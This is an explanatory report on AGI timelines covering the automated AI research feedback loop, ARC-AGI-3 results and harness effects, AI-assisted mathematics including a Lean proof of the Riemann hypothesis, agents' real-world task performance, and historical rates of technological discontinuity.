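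**Research judgement** may be harder to automate than coding because good judgement is harder to check. A program can quickly measure whether new code runs faster, but finding out whether a new network design was worth pursuing may take months and a great deal of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to help some parts of research more than others, which could produce a brief growth spurt. For example, if code already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, perfect code would run only twice as fast. If two steps in training cost the same and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls by only about half.

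AI research could also jump ahead without bringing AGI if AI's abilities improve unevenly. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms, which are all the loop requires, from the broad abilities that are useful in the rest of the economy. AI might get rapidly better at programming and mathematics, where it can practise on problems whose answers are easy to check, while improving slowly at biology, where it may have to wait for real experiments. They consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. But they note that narrow AI might discover how to learn from few examples or to keep learning while in use. Automated research could then find the missing idea that others are waiting for.

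### How strong the loop must be before full automation

The calculations with r begin once AI does all the research, but the loop could start to sustain itself earlier. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. It means that AI is sufficient to speed up its own progress even if the company gets no more human researchers or computing power. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Three quantities must multiply to more than 1:

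(returns to research) × (extra research effort per point on the index) × (points gained from better algorithms) > 1

They take the returns to research to be about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and total research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They use 6.5 for the last quantity, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The middle quantity must therefore be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point must make research at least 15% more productive. A rough calculation from what Anthropic's engineers report puts the current figure at about 9%, although it appears to be rising.

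The threshold is uncertain. If algorithms have improved 2.5-fold a year, one of the estimates Cunningham and colleagues list, the same calculation puts the threshold at about 18%. If they have improved tenfold a year, which is another estimate, the threshold is about 7%, and current AI would already be past it. Cunningham and colleagues call their calibration very rough. Chan and colleagues agree that the gains from AI hadn't reached the necessary level by September 2026, but think newer systems are probably approaching it.

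AI can also speed up its own progress by earning money that companies spend on more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues expect this wider loop to be slower, because companies have to build data centres. But the wider loop would ease the shortage of computing power that could otherwise stop the software loop.

### Are feedback loops unusual?

AI Impacts doubts that a feedback loop is enough reason to expect a jump. Positive feedback is common. People have long used tools to make better tools, for instance, and engineers use computers to design better computers. But such feedback rarely becomes fast and lasting enough to dominate everything else. Cunningham and colleagues report that progress in industries from farming to computer chips has slowed unless companies and governments kept adding researchers.

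Chan and colleagues reply that AI may do far more of the work of building its next generation than earlier technologies did. A faster chip speeds up the engineer's software, but the engineer still has to design the next chip. If a technology does 10% of the work and becomes ten times as fast, the whole job gets only about 10% faster. If it does 99% of the work, the same speedup makes the whole job about nine times as fast.

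This explains why AI might be an exception, but only once AI systems do nearly all AI research. Until then, AI Impacts' comparison with other technologies largely applies. Even after full automation, the feedback loop would weaken if r were below 1, as it seems to be in many other fields.

### How much time the loop could save

The loop brings AGI much sooner only if a lot of work remains when it starts. At a steady 4.5 months per doubling, ten more doublings of software would take 45 months. With the acceleration that Chan and colleagues calculate, the same ten doublings would take about 17 or 18 months, a little over two years less. Twenty doublings would take seven and a half years at the steady pace but about 19 months with the acceleration.

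If Byrnes is right that AI able to do excellent research could already do almost everything else, few doublings will remain once AI research is fully automated, and that automation will do little to bring AGI forward. Most of the time saved would come from the earlier period, when AI was helping people with research. The AI Futures Project's stages allow for a longer gap between automated AI research and AGI, because AI research could be easier for AI than many other kinds of intellectual work.

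### The conditions in order

This route to an early AGI depends on the following conditions, roughly in the order in which they matter:

1. **AI can do nearly all AI research, including the judgement.** The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of this. Cunningham and colleagues would rather know what share of technical advances AI produces, and want researchers at AI companies to describe where it still falls short.

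2. **It is cheap enough to run in large numbers.** The estimate of 2 million to 200 million researchers would be 100 times too high if expert-level AI cost 100 times as much to run as today's models.

3. **More labour can make up for limited computing power.** A company could test this by giving different teams random amounts of labour and computing power, though the experiment would be expensive. A cheaper way is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

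4. **The returns to research are above 1 and stay there long enough.** They must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits, and nobody knows how far away those are. To improve the estimates, companies would have to reveal how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the last of these.

5. **The gains reach other kinds of intellectual work.** Faster progress on programming tests isn't enough. AI would also have to improve quickly in fields where feedback is slow or expensive, or learn those fields from much less experience.

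6. **Companies and governments let the loop run.** Regulators could limit automated research, and companies could slow it down themselves. Local opposition already affects the supply of computing power: in the first three months of 2026, it led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States.

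## Do current systems lack something that scaling will not supply?

During 2026, AI systems did several things that sceptics had not expected from scaling. They worked out unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people need, and one helped a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis. But they still don't keep learning after release as people do, and they fail at many routine tasks inside the companies that built them. Developers also changed their training methods and tools, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from scaling.

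### Learning unfamiliar tasks

ARC Prize has built three generations of puzzles that people find easy and machines find hard. Each task in the second, ARC-AGI-2, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), between two and ten members of the public attempted each task, and at least two of them solved it. In December 2025, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at 37.6%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that its successor, Opus 5, had reached 90.4% by July 2026.

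The third generation consists of games that come with no instructions, rules or stated goals, according to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A player has to experiment to work out what each action does, guess what counts as winning and then plan how to get there. People with no preparation solved all 135 games in the original set.

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* sets out the scoring, which rewards a player for using few actions:

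score for a level = (human's actions ÷ AI's actions)², up to a maximum of 1

The human baseline is the second-best of ten first-time players. If that player needs 10 actions and the AI needs 100, the AI scores 1%. Only actions count, so thinking time doesn't affect the score. A model that finished every level but used 26% more actions than the human would score about 63%, so the score isn't the share of games a model solves.

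At the benchmark's release in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. The best was Claude Opus 4.6, at 0.50% after ARC Prize revised its figures in April. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* lists later scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on September 3.

### Two scores for one model

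GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day. The two results come from different harnesses, the programs around the model. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and uses "compaction", which replaces older material with a summary when a conversation gets long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and the total cost of the test at several levels of reasoning effort:

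| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

More effort lowered the cost because the model finished the games in fewer actions. It also raised the score a good deal with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the other harness. A likely reason is that a model that loses its reasoning after each move has to work out the same things again.

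OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already made this case in July, arguing that agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps, do best when they remember what they have done. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, preserving the reasoning and switching on compaction raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 7.8% to 38.3% without changing the model.

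Critics object that the 99.9% figure depends on a proprietary harness that rival developers can't use, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. This is a good reason not to use the figure to rank companies. The objection matters less when judging whether AI can learn unfamiliar games, because the harness contains no advice about them.

A harness that did contain such advice would be different. In tests with Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which people had built a special harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. Chollet similarly rules out harnesses made for the test, but accepts general settings that any customer can use, as long as developers report the settings and the cost.

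By that standard, memory management counts as part of the system. The 62.7% is better for comparing models, and the 99.9% is better evidence of what people can build with current technology. But ARC Prize doesn't regard either result as proof of AGI, because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules.

### Sample efficiency

Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. The average reduction was 51.7%, according to Live Science. Sutskever's complaint that models need far more practice than people therefore no longer holds when a model plays a new game of this kind.

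Opus 5's gain may still have come from training on similar puzzles. Work on the model continued after ARC Prize had published the format, so Anthropic could have trained it on many such puzzles without using the real ones. Anthropic hasn't explained the gain.

Witness, Guanghan Ning's private test that uses puzzle games, offers some evidence on this question. Opus 5 scored 43.4, about the same as two other leading models, and its lead over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on similar games, though the test can't show what data Anthropic used.

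People also bring experience to a new game, including years of moving objects around and often many hours of playing other games. A fair comparison would need a kind of task that neither people nor models had practised. If researchers kept the whole genre secret until the test, and models then improved as quickly as human beginners over several days, the gap in sample efficiency would be closed for practical purposes. So far it has closed in one genre and narrowed in an unknown number of others.

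### Memory and continual learning

The clearest example of a missing ability comes from the definition of AGI that Hendrycks and colleagues published in October 2025. They divide intelligence into ten abilities worth ten points each. GPT-4 scores 27 points and GPT-5 scores 57. GPT-5 gets full marks for mathematics but none for storing long-term memories. Because the scale stops at roughly the level of a well-educated adult, the mathematical results of 2026 couldn't raise GPT-5's total, but even a modest ability to form lasting memories could.

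The harness results show how far developers can get without that ability. Notes, preserved reasoning and compaction let a model use what it learned an hour ago without changing its parameters. Hendrycks and colleagues would still count the missing ability as a gap, because they think relying on a long context masks a lack of memory.

Models can also use notes written by other models. In Agno's *arc agi arcade*, a software vendor's test on ARC-AGI-3 games, a small Google model scored 37.33 without notes. With notes from GPT-5.6, it scored 96.42 and used 65,000 output tokens per game instead of 195,000. The result depends on how closely the notes matched the games, since notes on the same game would amount to a walkthrough. It is good evidence that one model can write notes that help another, but it doesn't show that either model became better at learning.

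Notes may not replace everything that people learn through practice, but some AI researchers already highly value models that can't learn on the job. In a poll of 28 OpenAI researchers, 27 preferred the company's newest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a 2024 model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). But the poll recorded only preferences, and nobody measured whether the model improved over time as the engineer would have.

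An employer could measure this directly by giving the same new job to several people and to agents that keep notes but have fixed parameters, then comparing how much each had improved after six months. If the agents improved as much as the people, the lack of continual learning would no longer be a reason to expect a long wait for AGI. No one has shown this yet. Lasting memory has become less of a practical problem, but ordinary products still lack learning that changes the network after release.

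### Original mathematics

FrontierMath is a set of difficult problems whose answers a computer can check, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. That December, OpenAI claimed a score of 40.3% for GPT-5.2 on the three easier tiers, according to *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025). ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 in September 2026.

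Those first and last figures aren't quite comparable, because Epoch corrected the problems in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the whole FrontierMath set, and the corrected Tier 4 has 43 problems instead of 50. The improvement is far too large for these changes to explain. But whoever wrote each FrontierMath problem already knew its answer, so the test can't show whether AI produces new mathematics.

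The Riemann hypothesis is a much harder test of that. It concerns the zeta function, which for large enough s is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and which mathematicians extend to the other complex numbers apart from 1. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that every other zero has real part 1/2, which would say a great deal about how the prime numbers are spread out.

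On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with an internal version of Claude. He wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, rather than as an ordinary paper. It ran to 17 million lines in 175,187 files. The next day, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in a statement quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

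A computer check of this sort can mislead in three main ways:

- The program may prove a slightly different statement from the famous one. The proof uses the definition of the Riemann hypothesis that was already in Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed the match, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).
- Someone may have slipped in an unproven assumption. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), found that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms.
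- The checking software may have a bug. Sutherland also ran checkers that other people had written separately, and they accepted the proof. Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, as reported in Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*.

A few of the extra checks were still running on November 22, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026). The certified result also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, but not for all the wider families of functions that interest mathematicians. Luke Sernau and collaborators have since rewritten the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length, and the shorter version has passed several independent checks too.

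The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved in late November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules come from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026). The delay is mostly procedural and gives little reason to doubt the proof.

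### How much the mathematician did

Alpöge's account, summarised in HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, is the main evidence on what he and Claude each contributed. He began serious work on October 6 and tried several approaches over the following weeks. On November 15, he and Claude made the breakthrough by combining several existing methods, and the generalised result followed a day later. He chose the direction of the research, while Claude supplied important ideas for combining the methods and, he wrote, "far outpaced me near the finish line". He admits that he doesn't yet understand some of the mathematics, which lies outside his field.

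He works for the company that makes Claude, so others may want to see the full record of the work. Some of the reporting is also unreliable. Mint repeats his remark that the project produced over 250,000 pages, but the figure was a joke, and he later apologised for it.

Even on a cautious reading, Claude did much more than write up a human's idea, which is further evidence against the claim that networks can't go beyond their training data. A sceptic can still say that Claude combined known methods and invented no new concept. Mathematicians also do much of their work by combining known methods, but some have had ideas that opened up whole new areas. Once experts can explain the proof, they will be able to judge whether it contains such an idea.

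Other results from the autumn are less certain. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes three of them:

- On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a Lean proof of Valiant's conjecture, a problem from 1979 about which algebraic formulas are hard to compute. Anthropic's paper admits that only AI readers had judged whether its Lean statements mean what the conjecture means. With the Riemann hypothesis, that statement was already in Mathlib.
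- A physicist on OpenAI's staff used GPT-6 Astra to write an 83-page paper that proposes a quantum theory of gravity. Nobody has verified it, and other physicists dispute it.
- The physicist Nathaniel Craig and Astra worked on how to define the Standard Model, the main theory of particle physics, on a grid of points. Craig supplied a strategy for refining the approach and Astra led the detailed proof. He calls the result "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice".

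These cases suggest that AI's originality is easiest to establish where a machine can check the answer. It is harder to establish in AI research, where ideas take longer to check. OpenAI asked its researchers who had thought of the main ideas behind two recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, they credited people with all of them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said his idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in other areas still credited people with all the main ideas.

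So the gap in original work has closed for some mathematical problems and begun to narrow in AI research. The most convincing further evidence would be an AI system choosing a research direction that experts had considered unpromising and that other people then found worth following.

### The physical world

The results of 2026 provide much less evidence about LeCun's claim that AI needs a model of the physical world. ARC Prize did see Astra turn unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules, invent a shorthand for them and use it to plan. These rules are a world model of a sort, and Astra built it by acting, which partly answers the complaint that language models only learn passively.

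But the games are small and always respond to the same action in the same way, so success at them is only weak evidence against LeCun's view and does not show that this gap has closed. A kitchen has soft objects, hidden objects and people who move things. A robot that could do ordinary housework in a home it had never seen, after about as much explanation as a new cleaner gets, would be strong evidence against his view.

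### Scaling, training or tools

Sceptics and optimists can both take the same result as support, because they count different things as scaling. The clearest case is GPT-5.6 Sol's rise from 7.8% to 38.3%. The gain came entirely from tools, since OpenAI didn't train a bigger network or use more data. Marcus would presumably take this as support for his argument that harnesses do what networks can't. But these tools contain no rules of reasoning and only stop the system from throwing away the network's own work.

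The rise from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is harder to explain. ARC Prize credits stronger logical reasoning, which describes the result more than its cause. The Decoder suggests that people may have labelled examples of good and bad moves in similar puzzles, and reinforcement learning may have rewarded exploration and planning. If so, the gain came from new kinds of training.

In mathematics, pretraining probably matters more, since OpenAI's models began solving many open problems after their loss fell. But a lower loss can come from a better method or from more computing power, and mathematics suits reinforcement learning unusually well because Lean can grade attempts automatically. Part of the improvement from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra was in efficiency. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the newer model scored 5.2 points higher on a test of professional work at less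 than a third of the cost.

None of this shows that scaling alone would have been enough. To find out, a company would have to train a larger model with last year's methods, train another with new methods but no more computing power, and compare both with last year's model. Leading companies probably run such experiments on a small scale, but have good commercial reasons to keep them private.

Even if scaling isn't enough, whatever is missing may not take long to find. In 2026, none of the gains on ARC-AGI-3 clearly required a new paradigm, meaning an approach as different from language models as they were from earlier AI.

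### Tests and real work

The best evidence against reading too much into these results comes from ordinary work inside AI companies. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compared forecasts of AI's time horizon with data that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of agents. He found that agents could do tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with an 80% success rate. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous or impossible tasks and broken tools.

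Benchmark-based estimates were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI, which works out at roughly six and nine hours. The original *AI 2027* scenario was off by a factor of more than 100. Naam thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks because a program must be able to grade them, while real work is messy.

Part of the difference comes from how people measure a task's length. METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer would take, and Naam acknowledges that an expert who knows the field could be up to ten times as fast. If the full factor of ten applied, the remaining gaps would be about threefold and fourfold, still large but much less startling.

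The company's own figures help explain the rest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the share of research tasks that agents completed on their own:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, doubling the length of a task lowered the success rate by only 11 points. If the same slope continued down to shorter tasks, agents would reach 80% at around

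3 hours ÷ 2^((80 − 46) ÷ 11) ≈ 21 minutes

This rough extrapolation is close to Naam's 16 minutes. The same agents can therefore complete nearly half of three-hour tasks and still fail at a fifth of twenty-minute tasks. The kind of work seems to matter more than its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

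Naam also argues that real-world ability is growing much more slowly than forecast. He finds that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success lagged far behind the forecasts between June and October. Growth looks faster at lower success rates. Agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, so their horizon at 23% success more than doubled in seven months. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. This could bias the figures upward if they learned what agents are good at, or downward if they trusted agents with harder work.

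The failures fit several of the alleged gaps. An agent that can't learn a company's code over months will do badly at work that depends on knowing it. OpenAI's researchers complain that agents show poor judgement about experiments and produce output that needs close checking. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct. But the data can't distinguish a lack of memory from poor judgement, missing instructions or general unreliability.

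A company could test whether agents fail mainly because they lack memory by drawing real tasks at random, before anyone knew which ones suited the agents, and giving each to several agents and several employees. Some agents would get months of notes on the company's work and others would start fresh. If the notes removed most of the failures, memory would be the main problem, and companies could fix much of it with better records. If the agents kept failing at the same rate, they would lack something more fundamental than memory.

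## How often does technical progress jump?

If current systems lack something fundamental, the date of AGI depends partly on whether progress jumps when someone finds it. Large jumps are uncommon in the history of technology, and the famous breakthroughs in neural networks were mostly smaller than their reputations suggest. But AI now improves so quickly that a jump equal to even two years of progress would matter a lot.

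### The historical record

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020) looked for jumps in trends ranging from ship size to syphilis treatment. The researchers gathered possible examples from their own knowledge, online searches and other people's suggestions. For each, they chose a measure, collected past records and worked out how many years ahead of the earlier trend each new record came. They called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years of earlier progress, and robust if it clearly fell outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

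A study of 38 trends found 88 jumps worth ten years or more of progress, spread over 20 of the trends. Of these, 39 were large, but only 14 of the large jumps were also robust. Those 14 came from ten events, including an Egyptian pyramid, a giant steamship, two telegraph cables and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic.

Nuclear weapons were another of the ten. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, writes that over about a thousand years, explosives went from roughly half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to roughly twice as powerful. That is two doublings. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT:

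log₂(4,500 ÷ 2) ≈ 11 doublings, or about 5,500 years at the old rate

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact data and puts the jump at about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. It also compares costs in 2014 dollars. TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, while an early nuclear bomb cost about $16,800 to make for each ton of TNT it could replace, or $111,000 including the cost of the whole project. These figures are rough, partly because the price of TNT excludes the other parts of a conventional bomb. But they suggest that nuclear weapons brought a jump in explosive power per kilogram, though not per dollar.

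Grace (2015) points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that the comparison between AI and a nuclear chain reaction is about a different jump, in which a pile of nuclear fuel quickly goes from inert to highly reactive.

Steady progress can also cause a jump. In 1903, the Wright brothers' aeroplane was about as fast as the record ocean liner of 1909, but it couldn't fly far. Aeroplanes kept getting faster without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly the necessary 1,600 miles. When one did in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the fastest liner, a jump equal to 351 years of progress at the earlier rate. The first intercontinental missile caused a similar jump in 1957, because a missile that coasts most of the way must be extremely fast to cross an ocean. Grace notes that anyone tracking rocket speeds separately could have predicted this. Uneven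 skills could cause the same kind of jump in AI.

The history of superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance, fits the missing-idea view better. They work only when very cold, and a theory from 1957 seemed to rule them out above about 30 kelvin (−243°C). In 1986, researchers found one that worked at around that temperature in an unexpected class of ceramics, and a year later a related material worked at over 90 kelvin. The jump equaled 140 years of progress at the earlier rate of 0.41 kelvin a year. The record then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year.

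The rate of progress often changes after a jump. Grace found a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If the pattern holds for AI, a jump would probably begin a period of faster progress, which would bring AGI forward by more than the jump alone.

### How well the record applies to AI

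AI Impacts (2019) found a large, robust jump in 32% of the trends it studied. It chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, and describes the cases as probably "heavily skewed" for this reason. The 32% figure is therefore best read as an upper limit for technology in general.

Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the bias. In *a prior for technological discontinuities*, he took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, read briefly about each and judged whether it had jumped. He thought 19 had, and considered 12 of those jumps big. If a third of the 12 big ones passed AI Impacts' stricter test, about 8% of technologies would have had a large, robust jump. A researcher from AI Impacts replied that the group had already studied eight of the 50 in detail and found jumps in only three. All three were large and robust, so Sempere's assumption of a third may be a little low.

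For AI, Sempere raised his estimate to a 30% chance that a large, robust jump will ever happen, with a 2% chance each year if it does. Over ten years this gives:

0.30 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰) ≈ 5.5%

He admits that he had no principled method for the adjustment.

The frequency of jumps also depends on what one measures. AI Impacts' counts, which include jumps that weren't robust, differ greatly between kinds of trend:

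| What the trend measures | Trends | Jumps of at least 10 years | Jumps of at least 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature of a product, such as the size of ships | 16 | 73 | 32 |
| A basic physical quantity, such as the brightness of lamps | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| How well a product does its main job | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Other things, such as prices or the output of an industry | 8 | 5 | 4 |

A determined person can build something enormous that isn't very useful. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it apparently never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. General intellectual ability is more like how well a product does its main job than how big it is, so it should improve more smoothly, though six trends are a small sample.

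The *Great Eastern* also shows that the size of a jump can depend heavily on the assumed trend. The ship was about 400 years early if ship sizes were growing exponentially. But the sizes of British warships fit a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, and by that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. If AI progress is already speeding up, an advance that looks like a jump may be close to the existing trend.

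A bigger problem with the comparison is that AI moves much faster than shipbuilding. Each trend had a large, robust jump once per thousand years on average, which makes one within the next decade seem very unlikely. But these jumps accounted for 14% of all the progress that AI Impacts measured. If jumps depend on how much progress people make rather than on how many years pass, a field that makes a century's progress in a decade should also have a century's worth of jumps in that decade.

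AI Impacts' ten-year threshold is also too high for such a fast field. If the length of task that AI can do doubles every four months, a ten-year jump would be 30 doublings, or a billionfold increase. A two-year jump would be only six doublings, but it would take AI from 16-hour tasks to 1,000-hour tasks, or about half a year of full-time work. Counts of ten-year jumps in bridges and ships are little evidence of how often AI might make a two-year jump.

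### Breakthroughs in neural networks

**AlexNet** drew many researchers to deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. It mislabelled 16.4% of the images in the annual ImageNet competition in 2012. Every team had mislabelled at least 25% in each of the two previous years. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts it three years ahead of the trend in the error rate. Cutting an error rate from 2% to 1% is probably harder than cutting it from 50% to 49%, so AI Impacts also tried two other scales. AlexNet was four years ahead on the logarithm of the error rate and six years ahead on its reciprocal. But the competition was only two years old, so there was hardly a trend to compare AlexNet with. AI Impacts didn't estimate how much of the gain came from extra computing power.

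AlphaGo, from Google DeepMind, beat the European Go champion Fan Hui in all five of their formal games. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, Brundage thinks its strength may have been a few years ahead of schedule. Some experts had expected to wait another decade, but in 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play in four years, and he was off by only a year.

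Computing power explains much of AlphaGo's lead. With one graphics chip, it would have been only slightly stronger than the best earlier programs, if at all. The largest version used 280 of them. More hardware alone raised AlphaGo's Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, from around 2,200 to well over 3,000. A lead of 800 points gives an expected score of:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−800/400)) ≈ 99%

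srconstantin (2017) points out in *performance trends in ai* that exponential growth in hardware raised the rating at a roughly steady pace at best. A program limited to hardware gains would therefore have needed ever larger machines. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, while Facebook's competing program had one or two.

AlphaZero learned several board games with one method, which some people consider a jump. AI Impacts hasn't investigated the claim and doesn't know whether anyone had previously put much effort into the problem, so there is no good estimate of how large any jump was or how much hardware contributed. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no ten-year jump for chess programs on standard computers between 1984 and 2018. The most notable jump it found, in 2008, was four years. The testers had introduced faster computers and a strong new program at the same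 time, and both seem to have contributed.

The transformer, from 2017, is the strongest candidate for a jump in method. Gundlach and colleagues trained small transformers and LSTMs, an earlier kind of network for text. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformers to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending this trend to the computing power developers used in 2017 gives a gap of about 77 times.

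To turn this into years, one needs a normal rate of progress. If better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, as one estimate has it, the average gain was about 2.5-fold a year, and a 77-fold gain was worth just under five years. But that average includes the transformer itself. Without it:

22,000 ÷ 77 ≈ 290-fold in 11 years, or about 1.7-fold a year

At this slower rate, a 77-fold gain would have taken over eight years. Extra computing power makes the transformer's advantage larger but doesn't explain it. Both figures are rough because Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from networks with fewer than 30 million parameters.

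GPT-3 came out in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, about ten times as many as the largest earlier language model, released a few months before. But models had grown fiftyfold in the previous year or two, and at that rate another tenfold increase would have taken roughly a year at most. GPT-3's size was therefore less than a year ahead of the trend. Its loss followed the existing scaling law, and extra computing power explains most of the gain. Wildeford's *GPT-5* describes it as the first of the series to be actually useful, but nobody has measured how many years of usual progress in usefulness it added.

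Heavy spending can also produce a jump in size, but a limited one. In the comments on Sempere's post, one reader imagined a secret American project that cost $1 trillion, 10,000 times as much as the AI projects of the day. By his calculation, it would have put computing power just under four years ahead of its trend.

**The reasoning models** of 2024, OpenAI's o1 and o3, work through a problem at length before answering. Wildeford recalls that o3's test results in December 2024 were well beyond what people had expected. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) offers a way to estimate the size of the jump. METR's time horizons doubled about every 135 days in 2025, up to GPT-5's release in early August, compared with every 185 days in 2024. The 219 days of 2025 before GPT-5's release contained about 1.6 doublings, which would have taken about 300 days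 at the 2024 rate. If o3's release accounts for the whole difference, as it might, the jump was worth about 80 days of progress, at least on programming tasks. Developers used more computing power for both training and answering, but they needed the new kind of training to benefit from it.

By these estimates, none of the breakthroughs reached AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. But AlexNet, AlphaGo and the transformer each brought several years' worth of progress, and all three came within about five years. Moderate jumps therefore look much more common in AI than the history of technology would suggest. However, these jumps were in particular tasks or training efficiency, not in general ability.

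### Abilities that appear suddenly

A network's abilities can also seem to jump when developers scale it up without changing the method. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which small models lack and larger ones have. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a model does no better than chance on these tasks until it reaches a certain size, then improves quickly. The tasks include adding long numbers, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian.

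Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the choice of measure might create the jump. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer is the accuracy per token raised to the tenth power:

| Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten tokens are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
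| 99% | 90% |

As accuracy per token rises from 50% to 70%, the model improves a lot but still looks useless. A rise from 90% to 99% then lifts its success rate from 35% to 90%. A plot of accuracy per token would show no sudden change.

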